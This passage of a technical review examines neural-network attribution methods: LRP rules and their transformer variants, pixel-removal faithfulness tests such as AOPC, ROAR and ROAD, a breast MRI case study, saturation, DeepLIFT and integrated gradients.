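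Continuity is desirable, but it doesn't make a method faithful, since a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly continuous. The recommended rule also can't assign negative relevance when the score is positive, so it loses one of LRP's main attractions. Ancona and colleagues criticised deep Taylor decomposition for assuming that the input contains no evidence against the class, which was false in the tasks they studied.

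Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe a compromise, the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions by replacing each weight $w_{jk}$ in the basic rule with $w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+$. They interpret it as a smoothed gradient that needs only one backward pass. In the small network, $\gamma=0$ gives $(4,0)$ and $\gamma=1$ gives about $(3.33,0.67)$. The explanation changes continuously as $\gamma$ grows, approaching $(3,1)$, and its values always add up to the score.

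Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that rules passing on only positive relevance can also produce maps that barely depend on the network's upper layers. LRP's developers responded with an experiment on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects, in which the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ marked the objects the questions referred to. They suggested that the problem might matter mainly in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared maps for 1,000 cases. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but the map looked the same when they kept the question and asked for an explanation of a wrong answer.

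They traced this to the network's design, which combines the question with each pair of image locations before the upper layers. The map could therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network answered, for example, "cube" and not "sphere".

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and they thought the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it found. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. LRP replaces gradients with ratios of changes over larger steps. The chain rule generally fails for such ratios, so LRP's attributions can depend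 on the intermediate layers.

Their counterexample uses these two networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$f$ and $g$ always give the same output, because the expressions inside their outer brackets differ only when $x_1<1$, and then both networks output zero. At the input $(3,1)$ both output 1. The attributions depend on how the basic rule handles the bias of −1, which $f$ applies in its second layer and $g$ applies in its first.

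| Treatment of the bias | Relevance in $f$ | Relevance in $g$ | Sum over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Included in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

Leaving the bias out preserves completeness but makes the explanation depend on the implementation. Including it makes the two explanations identical, because the rule then equals gradient times input. But the inputs then receive 2 units of relevance for a score of 1, and the bias receives −1. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the original LRP paper treats a bias as an extra unit, and on that view the relevance isn't lost. This is consistent, but the map doesn't show the relevance assigned to the bias.

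The rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives $(1,0)$ for both of these networks, but it fails on another pair. For non-negative inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ are the same function, and $x_2$ has no effect on it. At $(1,1)$, the rule gives $(1,0)$ for the first version but $(0.5,0.5)$ for the second, wrongly assigning half of the score to $x_2$.

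Montavon and colleagues say that they want to characterise a model's black-box behaviour, not its inner workings, and in black-box terms the two networks are identical. One could defend LRP by saying that the networks reach their outputs differently and that an explanation should reflect this, but that defence would suit someone studying the internal mechanism.

### Choosing a rule

Montavon and colleagues recommend starting with the deep Taylor rules and switching to $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ if the user needs negative relevance or the map is too diffuse. The second setting worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, but they found $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. If neither works, they suggest trying more rules and keeping the one with the best removal score. Their advice about the network itself includes using few fully connected layers and forcing the biases to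 be zero or negative during training. Choosing a rule by its removal score is practical, but that score is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Sixt and Landgraf quote a more worrying recommendation from a 2019 guide by LRP's developers. It says that people applying LRP to a new task should inspect the network's layers and also "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". A rule chosen that way is likely to give plausible maps, whether or not they are faithful.

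Speed is a clearer advantage of LRP. In the 2021 review, Samek and colleagues computed about 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16, a common image classifier, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering patches of the image one at a time. They acknowledge that LRP works only on networks that are made of standard layers or can be converted into that form.

### LRP for transformers

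Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which don't fit the rules above. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and its attention layers move information between them. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. LRP's original rules apply to units that add up inputs with fixed weights. Attention weights also depend on the input, so they should perhaps be assigned part of the relevance.

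Early adaptations of LRP to transformers were limited. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its version of LRP, now often called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance passes through the values and none goes to the queries and keys that determine those weights.

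AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so half goes to the attention weights and half to the values. To pass relevance back through the softmax, they expand it around its actual input. This step loses some relevance. They defend the loss by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output can't be attributed to any particular input. They use the epsilon rule for most other layers, but for image transformers they switch to the gamma rule because the maps are otherwise noisy.

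The AttnLRP paper reports that the method was more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on image transformers, and that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad failed to remove the noise in large transformers. The researchers also used AttnLRP to find individual neurons that mattered for an answer. Given the words "Ice bears live in the", a model continued with "Arctic". When they disabled a neuron associated with cold and activated others, the answer became "Desert" or "Candy Store". Unlike a convincing heatmap, this evidence comes from changing the model and observing its output, but it is a single example. Researchers have since developed relevance patching, which also uses LRP to estimate the effects of interventions.

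The equal split brings back the problem of implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $2\times3\times4=24$. If the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, the factors get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2\times(3\times4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also reports a test on handwritten digits with two attention networks that had no softmax and shared the same weights, but multiplied in a different order. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the multiplications prevents this regrouping, so the experiment shows a weakness of the rule more than an error in any real model's map.

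Their second experiment used BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They removed each token in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with these changes.

| Method | Correlation, single sentences (SST) | Correlation, longer reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
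| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights across layers and ignores the rest of the network. Both versions of LRP outperformed attention rollout and integrated gradients, but the simpler CP-LRP did best, especially on single sentences. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker results to its softmax rule, and found that bypassing the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. When they removed many tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the sentences and CP-LRP on the longer reviews.

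Removing one token at a time is an imperfect standard too. If the same point appears twice in a review, removing either instance may change nothing, although the model relied on both. In the small network from earlier, removing one input at a time gives 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which doesn't add up to 4. So the low correlations don't prove that LRP is unfaithful, but a correlation of 0.25 does mean that its scores poorly predict the effect of deleting a word.

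*Revisiting LRP* (2025) found relevance that the earlier transformer rules had lost. Transformers get the order of the tokens from a separate signal, the positional encoding. The paper pointed out that existing versions of LRP ignore this signal, which violates conservation and leaves out any contribution from a word's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses LRP's dependence on standard layers. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so it doesn't need a new implementation for each type of network.

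LRP's developers have also become more open about its drawbacks. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeat the original objection to gradients, but they acknowledge that methods like LRP, unlike gradients, have to treat parts of the model as linear or constant. They also acknowledge that the relevance of the tokens equals the score exactly only if all the biases are zero. They note that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient times input for that layer, and they implement the whole method as a modified form of gradient times input.

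Some researchers now use LRP to estimate sensitivity, which LRP's inventors meant to avoid measuring. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) aims to measure the average squared derivative of a forecasting model with respect to each input variable, but uses the average size of the AttnLRP scores instead. This works only if both quantities rank the variables in the same order. The rankings differ in Ancona and colleagues' investment example, where the investment with the smaller derivative accounts for most of the predicted capital.

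## What happens when the highlighted pixels are removed?

If a map correctly marks the evidence for a prediction, destroying its highest-ranked pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Pixel flipping tests for this drop, and it provides most of the numerical evidence that LRP's maps are more faithful than sensitivity maps. The name comes from an early version for black-and-white images, in which removing a pixel meant switching its value. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and to whole patches, and called the general version region perturbation.

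### The test step by step

The test needs a trained network, an image and a saliency map for that image.

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with uninformative values, such as random colours.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score.
4. Do the same with the next patch, leaving the earlier replacements in place.
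5. Stop after $L$ patches, and average the results over many images.

Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements. Samek and colleagues summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where the angle brackets stand for the average over images:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

Suppose that removing three patches lowers a score from 10 to 2. If removing them in one map's order gives scores of 10, 4, 3 and 2, the AOPC is $(0+6+7+8)/4=5.25$. If another map ranks the same patches in reverse and the scores are 10, 9, 8 and 2, the AOPC is 2.75. Both orders end with the same image, but the first map has the higher AOPC because it ranks the most influential patch first.

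Removing pixels in a random order serves as a control. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding a second reference, an order found by brute-force search for the best possible result.

Many papers use deletion and insertion curves instead. A deletion curve plots the output against the share of the image removed, most important parts first, and a smaller area under the curve indicates a better saliency map. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. Another variant removes the least important parts first. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, omits this variant because it produces the same inputs as insertion. For example, removing the least important 70% of a video leaves the same input as inserting the most important 30%.

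### Sensitivity analysis against LRP

Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP on ImageNet, a data set of object photographs, and on MIT Places and SUN397, two data sets of scenes. They took 5,040 images from each data set. At each step they replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch with uniformly random values, stopping after 100 patches, which cover 15.7% of the image. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

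LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets, deconvolution came second, and sensitivity analysis came last. The gaps were much smaller for scenes than for objects. Samek and colleagues attributed this to clutter, because a busy scene has evidence almost everywhere and removing pixels in a random order therefore works fairly well.

On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues had used one classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both collections of scenes. They argued that the SUN397 images lay outside the classifier's training distribution, so the derivatives described its behaviour where training hadn't shaped it properly. In their view, LRP and deconvolution suffered less because those methods capture more global features. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. It also raises a problem for the removal test, because a photograph with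 a hundred patches of coloured noise lies outside the training distribution too, whichever collection it came from.

In 2017, Samek and colleagues reported the same ranking of the methods for two more networks. With GoogLeNet and 5,040 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's score fell much faster when they removed patches in order of LRP relevance than in order of sensitivity. With 4,154 newsgroup posts, deleting the words LRP ranked highest reduced the classifier's accuracy more than deleting the words sensitivity analysis ranked highest.

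LRP's own developers ran all of these comparisons. To make them fairer, they used other researchers' classifiers without modification and didn't tune LRP's settings in the 2015 study. They also argued that the test doesn't artificially favour LRP, since it doesn't use conservation.

The pixel-removal test isn't neutral between LRP and sensitivity analysis. In a linear model, replacing $x_i$ with a random value of average $\bar r$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-\bar r)$ on average, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. This drop depends on the input value, which LRP uses and sensitivity analysis ignores. Samek and colleagues acknowledged part of this when they wrote that lowering a score by following the gradient requires a very particular change, whereas they were looking for regions where almost any change would lower it. The results are good evidence that LRP is better at finding such regions,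 but they don't establish whether an explanation should identify those regions.

A fast fall in the score can also be misleading. In their later review, Samek and colleagues filled the removed pixels with simple estimates from the surrounding image, a method called inpainting. With integrated gradients, the score fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. They noted that, unlike integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image to see which ones matter, didn't run into adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network fails, although a person would still recognise the object easily. Altering some pixels may therefore have a large effect even though most of the evidence is still in the picture.

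### Unnatural images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of the drop in accuracy after pixels are removed comes from the images looking unnatural rather than from lost information. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard ResNet-50 classifier got 76.68% of the intact photographs right but only 0.5% of the altered ones. The same kind of network, trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way, got 63.53% right, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there even though the original network couldn't use it.

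A steep deletion curve may show only that the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared several gradient methods with random masking and concluded that the unfamiliarity of the altered images and the loss of information both contribute to the drop in the network's score. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), existing removal tests often distinguish poorly between valid attribution maps and randomly generated ones.

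### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, a test they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the new networks do badly, the removed pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. They tested five removal levels, three data sets and 18 ways of ranking pixels, training five networks for each combination.

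The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after removing the top 90% of pixels. Lower is better. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that does not use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
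| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than ranking pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy gradients without squaring them, did even worse on Food 101. After Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels it ranked highest, new networks trained on the altered images still reached 83.14% accuracy.

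The gradient in the table keeps its sign, so pixels with large negative derivatives count as the least important, whereas sensitivity analysis would rank them near the top. The study therefore doesn't show that saliency maps are worse than random, although people sometimes cite it for that claim. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients first, the results were slightly better than random, which is still poor for sensitivity maps. The study didn't include LRP, so it isn't an independent check on the Berlin group's comparisons.

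The main objection to ROAR is that it doesn't test the network that the maps are supposed to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so its results reflect which features matter in the data set more than which ones the original network uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the limitation, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They recommended testing at several removal levels, because accuracy should fall sharply once all the pixels carrying that information are gone.

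A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows that the difference between the model and the data can greatly affect the result of a removal test. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone. They took this as proof that ROAR had correctly identified a bad ranking.

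But all 16 features also shared a common source of noise. A linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative features, because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model relied on those 12 features, and removing them harmed it. ROAR misses this reliance because a retrained model can find another way to cancel the noise. Whether the ranking was bad depends on whether one wants to know which features are informative about the label or, as faithfulness requires, which features this particular model used.

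### Information in the shape of the holes

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another flaw. If a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map highlights the object, and removing those pixels leaves a grey hole where the object was. A retrained network can get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

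Rong and colleagues described the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if the holes are plainly visible in the image, such as when every missing pixel has the same colour.

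To measure how much information the holes carry in practice, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network identified the correct class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their remedy is to make the missing pixels hard to see. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then compared how eight attribution methods ranked under different versions of the test. A correlation of 1 means two versions gave the same ranking.

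| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the versions of the test gave almost unrelated results. With the new fill-in, the results mostly agreed, and Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. They call the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". In their experiments, ROAD took 33 seconds per saliency method, while ROAR took over an hour. ROAD also tests the original network rather than a retrained one, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

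Two tests can agree and both be wrong if they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports such a bias. It ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal, neither of which uses information about the network. Accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at scattered random positions, and 28% after removing one random rectangle that covered half the image. Scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours than a large block is.

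This suggests that blurring a map, so that the removed pixels form blobs, is an easy way to improve its score. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make the map more faithful. Song and colleagues compared plain and blurred maps in 81 combinations of data set, method and removal level. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of them and the ROAD result in 78. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, was an exception. Before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported that smoothing the maps from its own method raised their ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

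Song and colleagues also constructed an extreme case of this flaw. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the first flip. A faithful explainer highlights whichever flip the model uses, which for some models is the second. Another explainer always highlights the first flip, regardless of the model. Removing the first flip destroys all information about the label, so the unfaithful explainer gets a perfect ROAR result and the faithful one doesn't.

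SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may owe part of their success to the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods and the random control removed pixels scattered across the image. Removing random blocks would have been a tougher control.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to avoid both the strange images and the leak. They fine-tune the network once on inputs with random parts missing, so that it adapts to holes whose shape reveals nothing about the class. During the test they remove only a random selection of the highlighted parts, and never more than they removed in fine-tuning. To check their metric, they degraded an explainer with increasing amounts of random noise, producing a series whose correct order they knew. Their metric recovered that order better than earlier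 ones did, on images, text and time series. But noise also makes a map less smooth, so a metric that only favoured smooth maps might pass the same check. And although one round of fine-tuning changes a network less than training it from scratch, the network being tested still differs slightly from the one that made the predictions.

### What should fill the holes?

Researchers can choose from many fill-ins for the removed pixels, from the mean colour to content generated by diffusion models (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*). In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and a series of fill-ins, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in.

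They proved that this happens even in a linear model. If the test sets removed values to zero, gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods. If it adds uniform random noise to the values instead, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The car detector from earlier, $f=x_1+5x_2$, shows why. In a photograph with four wheels and no licence plate, setting the wheel count to zero lowers the score by 4, and setting the plate count to zero doesn't change it. But noise in the plate count changes the score five times as much as the same noise in the wheel count. So the way the test replaces values partly determines in advance whether it favours methods that measure contribution or methods that measure sensitivity.

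Insertion rankings varied much less with the fill-in, which seems a reason to prefer them, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike anything in the training data. They think the metric mostly favours maps that quickly bring the image closer to that data. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly normal images.

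An ideal fill-in would remove all the information in a patch and leave a natural-looking image. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fill-ins they tested did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Realistic inpainting can also put back the evidence that was removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the saliency map correctly highlights the snow. If an inpainting model replaces that snow with more snow, the network's score hardly changes, even though the map was right. Picard and colleagues instead generate a fill-in image for each network that brings the activations feeding its last layer close to zero. This is a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural, but it is still imperfect.

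*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns of a related problem with text. Removal metrics may penalise attribution methods unfairly when the methods cause different amounts of information to be removed, so the paper adjusts the scores for the expected information loss.

### A case study in breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how these choices affect a medical application. They trained a vision transformer to sort MRI scans of single breasts into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. For each test scan, they made maps with seven methods, then removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the network's confidence at each step.

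They compared four ways of removing a patch. Two set it to an extreme "black" or "white" value outside the range of the test scans, and a third set it to the lowest intensity in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the saliency methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

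| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

When black patches replace the removed pixels, the methods are barely distinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all of them are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor results with black patches to the unnatural images that extreme values create, and consider attention masking the most principled option.

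They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy, but their figures support a milder claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods under every strategy, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The strategy mainly changed how much better than chance the methods did. This still matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the maps at all, and someone who tested only black patches could easily have concluded that none of the maps were any good.

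The choice of target class had a larger effect. Unlike Grad-CAM, attention rollout gives the same map for every class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion result from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Plain attention rollout scored 0.413, much worse than Grad-CAM's original result but better than its averaged one. They infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from being given the class to explain. Averaging may also be a bad way to use Grad-CAM, and they don't claim it is the best way.

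The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a map should be faithful to a network however well the network performs. That is true by definition, but the methods could rank differently on a more accurate network.

Some researchers now routinely repeat the test with a second form of removal. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fills the holes with the mean colour in one test and a blurred copy of the image in another, and *READ* compares masking parts of a video with dropping them from the input. This guards against results that depend on one arbitrary choice, but not against a bias that both choices share.

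Good removal scores also don't mean that a map will help people. *Sparks of Explainability* found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric all poorly predicted how useful maps were in practice. This isn't evidence that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness, because an unfaithful map can also help people do better, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows.

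## Why can a deciding feature have a gradient of zero?

The car detector from earlier is linear, so each feature has the same derivative in every photograph. In a deep network the derivatives change with the input, and a feature's derivative can be zero even though that feature produced the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

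The output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can account for the rise. But at $x=2$ the function is flat, so its derivative is zero, and sensitivity analysis and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of zero. Researchers call this flattening "saturation."

Sundararajan and colleagues based a requirement on the example and named it Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Despite the requirement's name, sensitivity analysis fails it, as the example shows with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

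### An early warning

Baehrens and colleagues had already described this problem in the discussion section of their 2009 paper, which proposed gradients as explanations. They consider three clusters of data points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class and the outer two to another. Only the horizontal coordinate affects the classification. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the explanation vector is zero where the classifier is most confident.

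As a remedy, they suggested the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction in which a small step affects the prediction most. In the example this direction is horizontal, so the Hessian identifies the relevant coordinate. The eigenvector doesn't distinguish left from right, because a step either way lowers the probability.

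As they acknowledged, the remedy fails where the probability is completely flat, because the second derivatives are also zero there. For the same reason, it is of little use for the class scores of ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces and so have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

They also suggested explaining a smoother approximation of the classifier. In one of their examples, the approximation that matched the classifier best had explanation vectors of zero deep inside each class. A smoother one gave vectors pointing towards the other class, which they thought might be more useful in practice. But it matched the classifier less accurately, so its explanations were somewhat less faithful.

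### Saturation in an image classifier

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay above the camera or to its left. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the label evidently didn't depend on them.

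They then took thirty random photographs and brightened each one gradually from black to its normal appearance. The output flattened out for every photograph, and for most it did so by 20% of full brightness. The class scores and the activations of the intermediate layers flattened too, so the softmax wasn't the only cause.

Flattening can distort a heatmap because it can shrink the derivatives of the deciding features more than the others. If it shrank every derivative by the same factor, the heatmap would not change, since it shows only relative values. In dim versions of the camera photograph, the largest gradients were on the camera, and the region above it gained importance only as the picture got brighter. The heatmap of the photograph at full brightness therefore showed the pattern of the small gradients that remained.

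The experiment may overstate the problem, because a good classifier should recognise a camera in a dim photograph. Some of the flattening may just show that the network has learned to ignore brightness.

### DeepLIFT

Both of the main replies to saturation compare the input with a baseline. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, runs the network on the input and on a reference input that the user chooses, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two runs. It then divides the difference in output, $\Delta t$, among the differences in the inputs, so that the contributions add up:

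$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i\Delta t}=\Delta t$$

DeepLIFT's backward pass works like backpropagation, except that its basic rule, Rescale, replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences between the ReLU's actual input and output and their reference values. This ratio is the average slope between the reference input and the actual input, and it can be well above zero where the derivative is zero.

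Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs but stops at 1, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$. At $(1,1)$ both derivatives are zero. Setting just one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other input is enough to keep it at 1. If we instead compare $(1,1)$ with a reference input of $(0,0)$, the ReLU's input changes by −2 and its output by −1, a ratio of 0.5. Each input therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, and together they account for the whole output.

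DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input passes 10. Just below 10, gradient times input assigns zero to both the input and the bias. At 10.01, it assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero assigns the input 0.01, the actual output.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but like LRP, it is not implementation invariant. It can also break its own summation rule in networks that multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as an example, and found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results for recurrent networks with such products.

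### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients keeps the ordinary gradient but evaluates it at many points. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, average each partial derivative along the line, and multiply the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

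In the one-variable example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is therefore $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the increase in the output.

The attributions always add up to the change in output, for a reason that takes only two steps to prove. Let $g(\alpha)=F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

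$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. Sensitivity(a) follows because a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so if only one feature differs, its attribution must equal the whole change in output.

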